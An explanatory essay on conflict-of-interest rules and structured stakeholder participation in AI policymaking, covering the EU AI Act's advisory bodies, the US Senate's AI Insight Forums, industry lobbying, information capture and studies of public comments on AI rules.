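# Conflict-of-interest rules and structured stakeholder participation in AI policymaking

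## What a conflict of interest is and who takes part in AI policymaking

Conflict-of-interest rules try to keep private gain from influencing the judgement of people who make or advise on public decisions. In AI policy, they apply to the officials who write rules for AI companies and to the outside experts those officials consult. They usually work alongside structured participation, in which a government fixes and publishes in advance who may take part in a consultation, how and when they may do so, and how it will respond to them. This lets people with a private stake take part openly, on known terms. A government that regulates AI needs both, because many of the people who understand the technology best also earn their living from it.

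The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it bans certain harmful systems, requires chatbots to tell users they are machines, and places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office, a department of the Commission, as the only body with authority to enforce the Act's rules on those models, which it has been able to do since 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary text that providers can sign to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The UN AI Panel, created by the UN General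 Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is a body of 40 scientists and other experts that writes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy.

### The definition

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where the political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). He defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). A patient's welfare is a primary interest, and money is the standard example of a secondary one.

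Sixteen years later the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, adopted this definition with one change. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the Institute's 2009 report, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. Thompson's "tends to" could suggest that bias is the normal result. The later wording does not imply that any particular person will be biased.

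For an official drafting a rule on AI models, the primary interest is a rule that serves the public. Secondary interests include pay, shares, promotion, professional recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. Most of these are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Written policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly. The National Academies chapter rejects the idea that money is necessarily more corrupting than other motives.

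A conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not it has swayed anyone. People who learn that they have one tend to take offence. One objection is that they are honest, so the interest makes no difference. But an outsider usually cannot establish what motivated someone, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People can also misread their own motives, according to Thompson's later work with the political scientist Archon Fung, which Harsha describes in *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*.

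The other objection is that people should ignore an official's shares and judge the decision itself. This has some force where someone can check the decision quickly. But often nobody can check it, or they can do so only after the damage has occurred, and many decisions are close calls with respectable reasons on each side. Decisions about rules for AI models are often like this. An official who sets the level of computing power at which a law applies will not find out for a year or more whether the level was right.

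Conflicts of interest vary in severity, which the National Academies chapter estimates from the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. Seriousness depends on the importance of the primary interest, how far the consequences reach, and how accountable the person is to others. A shareholder who drafts a legal threshold therefore has a much worse conflict than a shareholder who submits one of a thousand written comments.

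### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Many policies distinguish between kinds of conflict. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, written for governments, call a conflict actual when an official has private interests that could improperly influence her current duties. An AI Office official who owns shares in a developer she supervises has an actual conflict. A conflict is potential when the interest would clash with duties the official does not yet have. A fisheries official who owns the same shares has a potential conflict because she may one day transfer to the AI Office. A conflict is apparent when an interest looks capable of influencing the official but is not, as when a newspaper reports that she owns shares she sold years ago.

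The National Academies chapter advises against contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts. The contrast suggests that nothing is wrong until the person has favoured the private interest, which contradicts the definition. It also invites complaints based only on uninformed suspicion. The OECD's scheme avoids the first problem, because "actual" there means only that the interest could influence present duties, but the second remains. The European Commission's *horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) partly address it by defining a conflict as any interest that may compromise an adviser's independence or that people may *reasonably* perceive as doing so. A new policy could usefully copy the word "reasonably" and add that the reasonable observer knows the relevant facts.

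### Corruption, opinion and representation

Once a private interest has actually compromised an official's work, the OECD prefers to call the situation misconduct, abuse of office or corruption rather than a conflict of interest. An ethics officer can settle a conflict of interest with a form and a conversation, while misconduct needs an investigation.

A strong opinion is different from a conflict of interest. A researcher who has argued for ten years that advanced AI is dangerous, or that regulation will ruin open-source software, may have no private stake in either view. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025), which covers the committees that advise the US government, allows such a person to serve as long as new evidence could still change her mind, though the committee may then need other members with contrasting views.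 The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, asks candidates to sign a statement about conflicts but leaves out bias, which it considers too subjective to judge. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* does ask the academies that nominate people to consider whether a candidate can respect other views. Balance suits opinions because members can hear and answer one another's arguments. It does much less to offset financial interests, because members who own shares in rival companies may still agree on whether their industry should be regulated.

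The most important distinction in designing a process is whether a participant openly represents an interest. Under the European Commission's 2016 rules, a "Type A" member of an expert group sits in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest. A "Type B" member is an individual who represents an interest shared by several organisations. A "Type C" member is itself an organisation, such as a company, campaign group, trade union or university. Only applicants for Type A seats file a declaration of interests. Type B and C members must instead appear in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists.

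When officials find that a Type A applicant has a conflict of interest, they can turn her down, keep her out of certain discussions, drafting or votes, or appoint her as a Type B member. Appointing her as Type B removes the conflict, even though her employer and shares stay the same, because Type B members are representatives and don't ask others to treat their judgement as disinterested, as independent Type A advisers do. Her influence is unchanged, so the other members, and readers who know whom she speaks for, now have to guard against bias in her advice.

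The newer AI bodies follow the same division. The EU Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, while the Advisory Forum brings in industry, civil society and academia. The UN General Assembly set up the UN AI Panel separately from a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts, while the Dialogue is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders".

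### Four cases

Suppose an employee of a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable models, applies to join an independent panel on how to test such models. Her salary depends on a firm whose costs the panel's advice could raise. The National Academies' 2025 policy would exclude her because she currently works for an organisation whose finances the committee's work could directly and predictably affect. The only exception is for an unavoidable conflict, where the Academies can find nobody else who has the expertise, is available and has no conflict, and they must then disclose the conflict on their website and in the committee's report. She could still represent her company in an industry seat.

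For an academic with a grant from the same laboratory, the answer depends on the grant's terms. The 2025 policy exempts research support awarded on merit with no restrictions on how the academic does the research or publishes the results. It does not exempt consulting fees. One reason for the distinction, given in the 2009 chapter, is that consulting raises the researcher's own income, while a university can review a research contract for data access and publication rights. The exemption still seems generous for an academic whose whole group depends on one company's funding. Even an unrestricted grant comes up for renewal, and the same chapter treats long-term funding as a stronger influence than a single award.

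The campaigner's case is harder to classify. She works for a charity whose largest donor owns shares in AI companies, though neither she nor the charity owns any. On a literal reading, the National Academies' list of financial conflicts does not cover her, because her employer has no financial stake of its own in the outcome. Thompson's definition does cover her if she sits as an independent expert, since she has a secondary interest in keeping the donor. How much this matters depends on the donor's share of the charity's budget and the length of the relationship. It is also unclear which way the donor's interests would push her, because a donor with shares in one developer might gain from strict rules that hurt its rivals. The Academies' policy would reveal part of this, since members must disclose ties from the last five years to any organisation that has taken a public position on an issue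 central to the committee's work. They must also disclose anything else that could significantly affect public perception of the committee's objectivity.

In the last case, an official at a regulator hopes to work for an AI company in a few years. If he is already negotiating for a job, the conflict is clear, since the OECD notes that governments widely regard such talks while in office as a conflict of interest. His hope alone also fits the definition if he decides matters that his future employers care about, but he has no contract or shareholding to declare on a form. A workable rule therefore has to apply to something that leaves evidence, such as a job application or a first talk with a recruiter.

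### Why governments ask interested parties at all

A government that consulted only people with no stake in AI would avoid most of these difficulties, but it would know rather little about the most advanced models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, and universities alone produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the training data or the length of training.

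Outsiders can estimate some of the missing information, particularly how much computation went into training, but their estimates can be wrong in ways that matter for the law. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train the company's Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law. McCandlish warned that this threshold alone could miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

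A regulated company thus held a fact that bears directly on where the legal threshold should be set, and released it while arguing for a particular threshold. The advice does not look self-serving, because McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He bases this on his belief that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, whose figures he cannot see. On the same day, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, noted that laboratories rarely share such data, and in the same article argued over whether loss should be a basis for limits on AI development.

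The AI Office depends less on companies than most governments do, since it can demand information from providers and evaluate their models itself, but it still has to know what to ask for. A regulator that relies on companies for this knowledge also risks regulatory capture, in which an industry steers policy towards its own interests. Other groups have useful knowledge that companies lack. Rightsholders know how the use of their work in training affects them, and civil society groups can report harms that a developer has no reason to look for.

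### Three aims that pull against each other

A process that draws on all these people has three aims, any two of which can conflict. Efficiency means producing a usable text on time. Objectivity means judgement free of private interest. Broad deliberation means that the people a rule affects are heard and can answer one another.

Drafting the Code of Practice involved a trade-off between efficiency and deliberation. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Act required the text by 2 May 2025. *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) dates its publication to 10 July, 23 days before most of the providers' obligations took effect. Reading a thousand participants' views takes time, though this may not explain the whole delay.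 The Commission chose speed over consultation in early 2026, when it went ahead with guidelines and amendments to the Act before the Advisory Forum existed. ECNL complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that this work lacked structured stakeholder input because the Forum's members were not selected until nine months after applications closed.

Pursuing objectivity can also reduce efficiency, since every exclusion shrinks the pool of people who can do the work. The InterAcademy Partnership observes that the most competent people in a field often hold several posts, some of which look like conflicts, so it decides case by case. A rigid rule can exclude experts for almost no gain. In an example Harsha gives, US ethics rules kept an education economist from working on federal student-loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, still had student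 debt.

The Advisory Forum illustrates the tension between objectivity and deliberation. It exists to involve affected groups in applying the AI Act, so it has to admit people with a stake in how the Act is applied. ECNL, a civil-society organisation, counts 36 of the Forum's 174 members as representing organisations registered as non-profits, and asks whether the Forum will become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". ECNL has its own interest, since one of its staff holds a seat. Its count is also only a rough measure of independence from business, because a trade association can register as a non-profit and a university researcher with no company ties may fall outside the 36.

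## How unstructured consultation distorts AI policy

Consultation is unstructured when officials decide as they go along whom to hear, when and about what, and do not have to explain what they did with the answers. The usual forms are private meetings, phone calls and dinners with executives. An open call for written comments is more orderly but has some of the same problems. Even if nobody behaves badly, the process distorts policy when officials end up with a different rule from the one they would have written after hearing every affected group with equal care. Regulatory capture is a narrower charge because it requires an industry or other special interest to have steered the policy by its own efforts.

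### Concentrated stakes and paid staff

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of unequal influence in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise, but a large group whose members each have a little at stake usually will not, even if it has more to lose in total.

Suppose a rule on safety testing would cost each of five developers €20 million and save each of 50 million people €4. The rule is worth having, since it would save €200 million and cost €100 million. But a developer could sensibly spend millions opposing it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to read the draft to save €4. An official who listens to whoever turns up will hear five well-prepared objections and almost no support.

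In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) applies Olson's argument to technology law and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as contract and liability for harm. Olson's argument is not enough to support that conclusion, because companies can also organise to prevent a rule, and the scattered public then loses by not having one.

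Other organised groups besides AI developers have a lot at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools and universities, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies among the interests that AI threatens and that might try to sway a regulator. On copyright, for instance, developers face publishers, record companies and film studios that can also afford lawyers. But a tenant rejected by a screening algorithm has no such organisation to represent her, and may never learn that software played a part.

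Organisations with more at stake in a policy tend to spend more staff time on it. A large company can pay someone to follow a proposal from the first rumour to the last amendment, while a charity may have one policy officer covering AI and several other subjects. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. An interviewee in the same paper said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024), a joint report by critics of the technology industry, puts federal lobbying by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2023 at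 about $64 million, though not all of that concerned AI.

These figures measure access, which is only a rough guide to influence. A hundred lobbyists with conflicting demands may have less influence than one adviser whom a minister trusts.

### What policy experts believed in early 2024

Most of this activity leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues asked people who had watched it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, with a few in Britain and the EU, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of possible routes of influence, asked which mattered most in AI policy, and then asked for examples.

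Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, meaning lobbying meetings and events, in 13. Influence through universities and think tanks came up in ten interviews, and "information management", in which companies choose which facts to release, came up in nine. Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives came up in seven, as did the media.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried about where its influence might lead, and most feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. Older economic theories of capture focus on that danger, as does much of the public debate about AI, where the concern is that large developers will ask for strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

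The counts record the opinions of a small, hand-picked group, interviewed when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Some probably mentioned routes they would otherwise have forgotten because they were shown a table of mechanisms. The researchers also asked only about harmful influence by companies, so the interviews provide little evidence about campaigners and donors, or about cases where a company's advice improved a policy.

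### Setting the agenda before consultation opens

Before officials invite comments, somebody has already decided what the problem is and which solutions to ask about. The interviewees described several ways companies affect those decisions. Some tell politicians that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. Some publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for official ones. Others move the discussion to engineering details, where they have the better figures. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

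Wei and colleagues do not treat all of this as harmful, since a voluntary safety policy may be good and worth copying. But other groups often arrive too late to propose an alternative. A policy executive at a European think tank told them that the stage before a draft exists is potentially the most important, because it determines what the law will look like, and that powerful companies may be more involved than others at that stage.

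US law does little to correct this. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) explain in *Rulemaking in the Shade* that the formal comment process gives everyone equal access only once an agency has published a proposal. The agency and interest groups may negotiate extensively while staff are drafting the proposal or after the rule is final, and the legal requirements on record-keeping and equal access do not cover those stages. A group that first reads the proposal on the day it is published may therefore be a year behind groups that negotiated during drafting.

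### The US Senate's AI forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a plan for AI legislation. He said ordinary committee hearings would not be enough and promised a series of "AI Insight Forums". He and three other senators held nine of them between 13 September and 6 December 2023, all invitation-only and closed to the public and press. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, pieced together who attended and what they discussed. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, where they were not allowed to ask questions.

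Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests over the series. According to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, the organisers aimed to include developers, users of AI, academics, trade unions and civil rights leaders. They invited all of these groups, but in very uneven proportions. Miller estimates that around 60% of guests at the first and most visible forum were technology-company figures. The fourth was better balanced. Its sixteen guests included seven from industry, three academics, two from civil society and two consultants. The ninth, on national security, included two civil liberties groups and one union, but the guests were largely from technology and defence companies. Friends of the Earth and its partners calculate that 41% of participants across the series had ties to the technology industry.

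An invitation did not guarantee much time to speak. At the fourth forum, sixteen people shared two hours. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity in technology, said she had no chance to raise her hand again to discuss algorithms that treat borrowers unfairly. Several people in the room told Miller that the chief executive of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of airtime.

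At the eighth forum, Schumer asked everyone for their probability that advanced AI would end in catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. He took this as a sign that interests dictate beliefs. The beliefs could also come first, since someone who thinks AI is safe is more likely to invest in it or work for a company that builds it. Either way, senators who invite mainly people from AI companies will hear lower estimates than a wider group would give.

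Many guests thought well of the forums. People who attended the second described it to Miller as thoughtful and civil, and one said in VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* that industry and civil society had engaged in good faith. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group whose president took part in the forum on privacy, credits the series with educating policymakers. The organisers also published links to the guests' written statements, but the public cannot read how the senators responded.

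The senators' 31-page roadmap, released in May 2024, encourages Senate committees to consider various kinds of legislation. Schumer called it "balanced" between innovation and risk, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). IBM's chief executive praised it, while reactions from civil society were almost uniformly negative, as Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* records. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation that had sent a speaker to the ninth forum, complained that the roadmap barely acknowledged risks to civil rights, despite the "mountains of evidence" organisations had provided.

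Within a week, thirteen organisations, including Friends of the Earth, answered with a joint "shadow report". It sorts 206 pieces of evidence on AI's harms into eleven subjects, including labour, immigration, poverty and climate change. The contributors say the roadmap left out several of these subjects. They also object that the senators promised $32 billion of public money for AI research without committing to any regulation, and that the forums used up months in which Congress could have acted. According to Lawfare, Schumer replied that he had never intended the roadmap to produce legislation, only to inform the committees that would write it.

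The contributors go too far when they write that Schumer curated private forums "rather than hold public hearings". Miller lists several Senate committee hearings on AI in the same week as the first forum, and at least one of them has a public transcript.

The agenda probably influenced the roadmap's priorities more than the guest list did. Even by the critics' count, guests with industry ties were a minority over the whole series. Partnership on AI's *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation* notes that people from inside and outside industry testified, yet the roadmap put innovation, industry's priority, first. (Partnership on AI has companies among its members.) Schumer had put innovation in the title of his framework three months before the forums began. At the ninth forum, he referred to China eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks, then put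 the first few questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the forums influenced the senators' roadmap, because there is no public record of the discussions and no explanation of which evidence the senators accepted and why.

### Information capture

Officials can also lose control of a policy by receiving more material than they can read. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens in US agencies. The law requires an agency to consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, regardless of length or quality. Well-funded participants can therefore send letters, studies, comments and appeals for as long as the process lasts. Agency staff fall behind, and groups with less money stop taking part because they cannot keep up either. The agency then loses the people most likely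 to point out what is wrong or irrelevant in the remaining submissions, and ends up relying on the participants who produced them.

Wagner, a law professor, calls this information capture. It affects even officials determined to resist pressure, because they lack time and expertise. It can also happen unintentionally, if every participant sends all the information it has. She developed the idea from pollution rules, but it should apply to any technical field whose details the public finds hard to follow.

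AI policy seems to suffer at least as much from a lack of information as from information overload. Overload came up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, while companies' control over which facts to release came up in nine. One example was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. Both problems leave officials dependent on the company, but the remedies differ, since limiting the length of submissions reduces overload without supplying missing facts.

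Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in public comments on AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets (public files on a proposed rule or request for information) at 10 US federal agencies. All 40 dockets had led to some response from the government, such as a report or guidance. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, along with unreadable files, supplementary attachments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used an AI model to find every source the comments cited. In a check against documents they had labelled by hand, about four in five of the passages the model picked out were correct.

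A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table compares the other groups with businesses at equal comment length.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited more legal and government documents than the firms they often represent, which suggests that companies leave the formal argument to their associations. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 41.9% of all citations to research, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they cited them.

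Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that comments *alone* are a means of information capture, because companies supplied less technical material and less research than other commenters. One would expect the opposite if companies were capturing agencies through comments. Tran and colleagues add that the result fits poorly with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based" policy.

This is good evidence that companies are not overwhelming agencies with academic research, but weaker evidence against information capture as Wagner describes it. Her mechanism depends on total volume, which a comparison at equal length leaves out, and businesses filed 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. Citation counts also miss information that only a company has. A developer that describes its own test results may have nothing to cite, which will make its comment harder for officials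 to check.

The study's title comes from a distinction by the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "honest broker" widens the range of options before a policymaker, while an "issue advocate" argues for one of them. Tran and colleagues classify civil society groups as brokers and businesses as advocates. Their data do not support this very well because, as they acknowledge, they did not record which options a comment favoured, and a campaign group can cite thirty sources that all support the same option.

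Much of the influence on AI rules also occurs outside any docket, in private meetings and through lobbying, congressional testimony and the press. Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage in these channels, but their study cannot show what happened there. It also cannot show whether a comment changed anything, since many of the dockets have not yet produced a regulation.

### Funding research and leaving ties undisclosed

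Companies can affect the evidence before anyone cites it. Academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies can provide, which favours research useful to the provider. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies can also support scholars who already agree with them, by endowing professorships or offering seats on advisory boards. This gives one side of the debate more time, money and prestige, even though nobody has changed their mind.

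AI research has close ties to industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were each among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research. It also cites earlier work which found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. Ties this common are a reason to tell readers who paid for the research, but not to dismiss it, since little would remain.

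*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), a prominent policy article by seventeen researchers, argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting measures that would be hard to reverse. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks and Anyscale, all of which future regulation might affect.

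In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had affiliations besides their universities and that the piece reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues rightly consider this inadequate because it still does not name the companies. Readers cannot judge whether an affiliation matters unless they know what it is and which author has it.

This does not show that the five wrote the article to protect their companies, or that its argument is wrong. Twelve other researchers also signed it. The article calls for incident reporting and a registry, which a company that wanted only delay would have little reason to support. Casper and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, believe that demands for more evidence have often served to postpone regulation, as with tobacco and fossil fuels. But they too warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as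 part of one camp.

### Campaigners, donors and crowds

Non-commercial groups cause some of the same distortions. Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but after statistical correction they found no reliable difference between the types of commenter. Just over half of the 779 commenters cited themselves at least once, but the 38 organisations that did so most often (the top 5%) made 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

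Self-citation is often reasonable, because a specialist organisation may have done the only study on a question. But an official who sees the same finding in several dockets may mistake it for a consensus. Businesses may also cite themselves more than the figures show, because the method detected self-citation better in research articles than on websites, which businesses cite most.

Donors have a less visible effect. A foundation can overcome Olson's problem for one cause by paying for staff that the scattered beneficiaries would never fund themselves, and without such support many public interests would go unheard. But the donor decides which interests to support. Wagner observes that public interest groups struggle to take part in technical rulemaking when the risks are hard to make vivid to donors, the public and the media. Important but dull subjects may therefore have no advocate. And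 if six groups submit comments, an official who does not know that one foundation funds them all may count six independent opinions.

The size of this effect in AI policy remains unclear. Wei and colleagues mention special interests outside industry only in passing, and Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funder.

Mass campaigns raise a different problem, because the number of letters depends largely on how many supporters an organiser can reach. The comments that Tran and colleagues removed included 2,024 short form letters, all copies of two near-identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small business serving entertainment clients. Both object to changes in copyright law that OpenAI and Google wanted, and the senders may well have a real grievance.

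Tran and colleagues excluded mass-campaign letters, citing earlier research that found mass comments have little measurable effect on final rules. If that finding holds, officials are more likely to ignore what a campaign's members have in common than to give the campaign too much weight. The study also excluded 8,327 comments from individuals as too short, so it provides much more information about organisations than about the public.

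### What officials lose by shutting companies out

Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture but reject excluding companies from AI policymaking. They regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, suggests that only people close to the development of the most advanced AI systems may be able to understand them and anticipate new risks, but he warns against letting companies alone decide what regulators know.

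Officials who lack this knowledge can write rules that defeat their own purpose. Suppose a law required a developer to repeat every safety test whenever it changed a model. A campaigner might not object, but an engineer would ask whether fixing a minor fault counted as a change, because if it did, developers would have a reason to leave faults alone. The computing threshold that Anthropic's McCandlish warned about is a real example, since outsiders' estimates gave little indication that capable models might fall below it.

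Dickinson treats the same ignorance as a reason to regulate less. He argues that no legislature can gather the detailed, changing information it would need to govern a technology like AI. This is a serious objection to precise technical rules that officials write alone, but a weaker one to rules that they draft with advice from developers, users and critics and revise when circumstances change.

Companies kept out of formal consultation would still lobby through phone calls and private dinners, and campaign groups would lose the chance to read and answer the companies' arguments. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful expertise mixed with points that suited the company. To tell the two apart, government needs people who understand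 the subject and do not depend on the company for their facts. Wei and colleagues count building that expertise among the most urgent needs in AI policy.

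## Choosing the form of participation and allocating the seats

Officials who want knowledge from interested parties without depending on them have to decide how those parties will take part, and the best form depends on the question. Suppose a government is writing a rule on AI tools that rank patients for hospital treatment. People who can test a tool should answer technical questions, such as whether it ranks women below equally sick men. Staff at a small hospital know more than academics do about whether the rule is workable there, including whether the hospital could keep the required records. Deciding how much unfairness to accept in return for shorter waiting times is a choice between values, so experts can explain the consequences, but their preferences should count no more than a patient's.

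Most rules involve both technical questions and value choices. The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level. An engineer can estimate the risk, but deciding what is acceptable is a value choice. Officials therefore often need more than one form of participation for a single rule.

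### Seven forms compared

The ratings in this table are rough, since a badly run panel can be slower and less independent than a well-run hearing.

| Form | Speed | Breadth | Independence | Cost to participants | Typical failure | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open written comment | Weeks to months | Open to all, though organised groups write most | None expected | Low for a letter, high for a study | Officials cannot read or weigh it all | Workability |
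| Public hearing | Days, plus preparation | Narrow | None expected | Travel and preparation | Famous guests use up the time | Workability, testing claims |
| Standing stakeholder forum | Slow to set up, faster afterwards | Fairly wide | Members represent interests | High and recurring | Well-staffed members dominate | Workability |
| Independent expert panel | Months | Narrow | High if well screened | Low if paid | Experts present value choices as technical | Technical fact |
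| Expert-chaired working groups | Months | Wide | Chairs independent, participants not | High | Chairs cannot keep up with the input | Technical fact, workability |
| Standards committee | Years | Wide on paper | Low | Very high | Companies write the text | Technical detail |
| Citizens' assembly | Months | Few people, but a cross-section | High | Low if paid | Officials ignore the result | Value choice |

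Written comments are the easiest way to discover problems officials hadn't thought of. They are a poor way to settle a dispute, because commenters rarely have to answer one another. A hearing can settle one if officials are allowed to ask follow-up questions, but senators at the first of Schumer's AI forums were not allowed to ask them. Working groups with independent chairs, which the EU used for its Code of Practice, let many people comment on a text while a few control the wording.

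Standards committees are slow even when they work normally. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites a median of 28.5 months from the European Commission's request to a finished standard. A government that needs a rule within a year should probably choose another form of participation.

### Separating those who speak from those who judge

One way to combine these forms is to set up two bodies. Companies, campaigners and other interested parties sit in one and argue openly for what they want. Independent experts sit in the other and judge the factual claims. Officials then make the decision, including any choice between values.

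Suppose developers tell the stakeholder body that a proposed safety test would cost €2 million per model, while campaigners put the cost at €200,000. The expert panel can ask both sides for their calculations, estimate the cost itself and publish its reasons. Developers can then take part without being treated as neutral, and the panel doesn't need a member from every affected group. Strict conflict-of-interest rules also become easier to accept, because an expert excluded from the panel can still be heard in the stakeholder body.

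The design only works if the panel receives the disputed claims from the other body and answers them in writing. Otherwise officials get two sets of advice and can follow whichever they prefer.

The EU appointed both of its advisory bodies on 1 June 2026. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel judge technical questions. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) required them to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. The Advisory Forum is for interested parties. The Commission blurred this division in its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), by promising "independent technical expertise" from the Forum too.

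The formal link between the Forum and the Panel is weak. Article 67 of the AI Act established the Forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national government representatives. The article does not require the Panel to answer the Forum's claims. The Panel's chair and vice-chair did attend the Forum's second meeting to explain their work, but a standing procedure for sending disputed facts from the Forum to the Panel would be more useful than an occasional visit.

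### How the EU filled its Advisory Forum

The Commission opened applications on 17 July 2025 and closed them on 14 September, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). It chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. Article 67 requires members to have recognised expertise in AI. It also requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between larger firms and small or medium-sized ones. The Commission also sought a balance of gender and geography, and specialists in the different sectors the Act covers.

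Article 67 does not specify how many seats each category gets. The civil-society organisation ECNL objects that groups working for rights and the public interest hold only a fifth of the seats. Whether that breaks the law depends partly on how many academics sit in the Forum and whether they count as non-commercial, which the article does not specify. A minimum share for each category would have made the complaint easy to settle.

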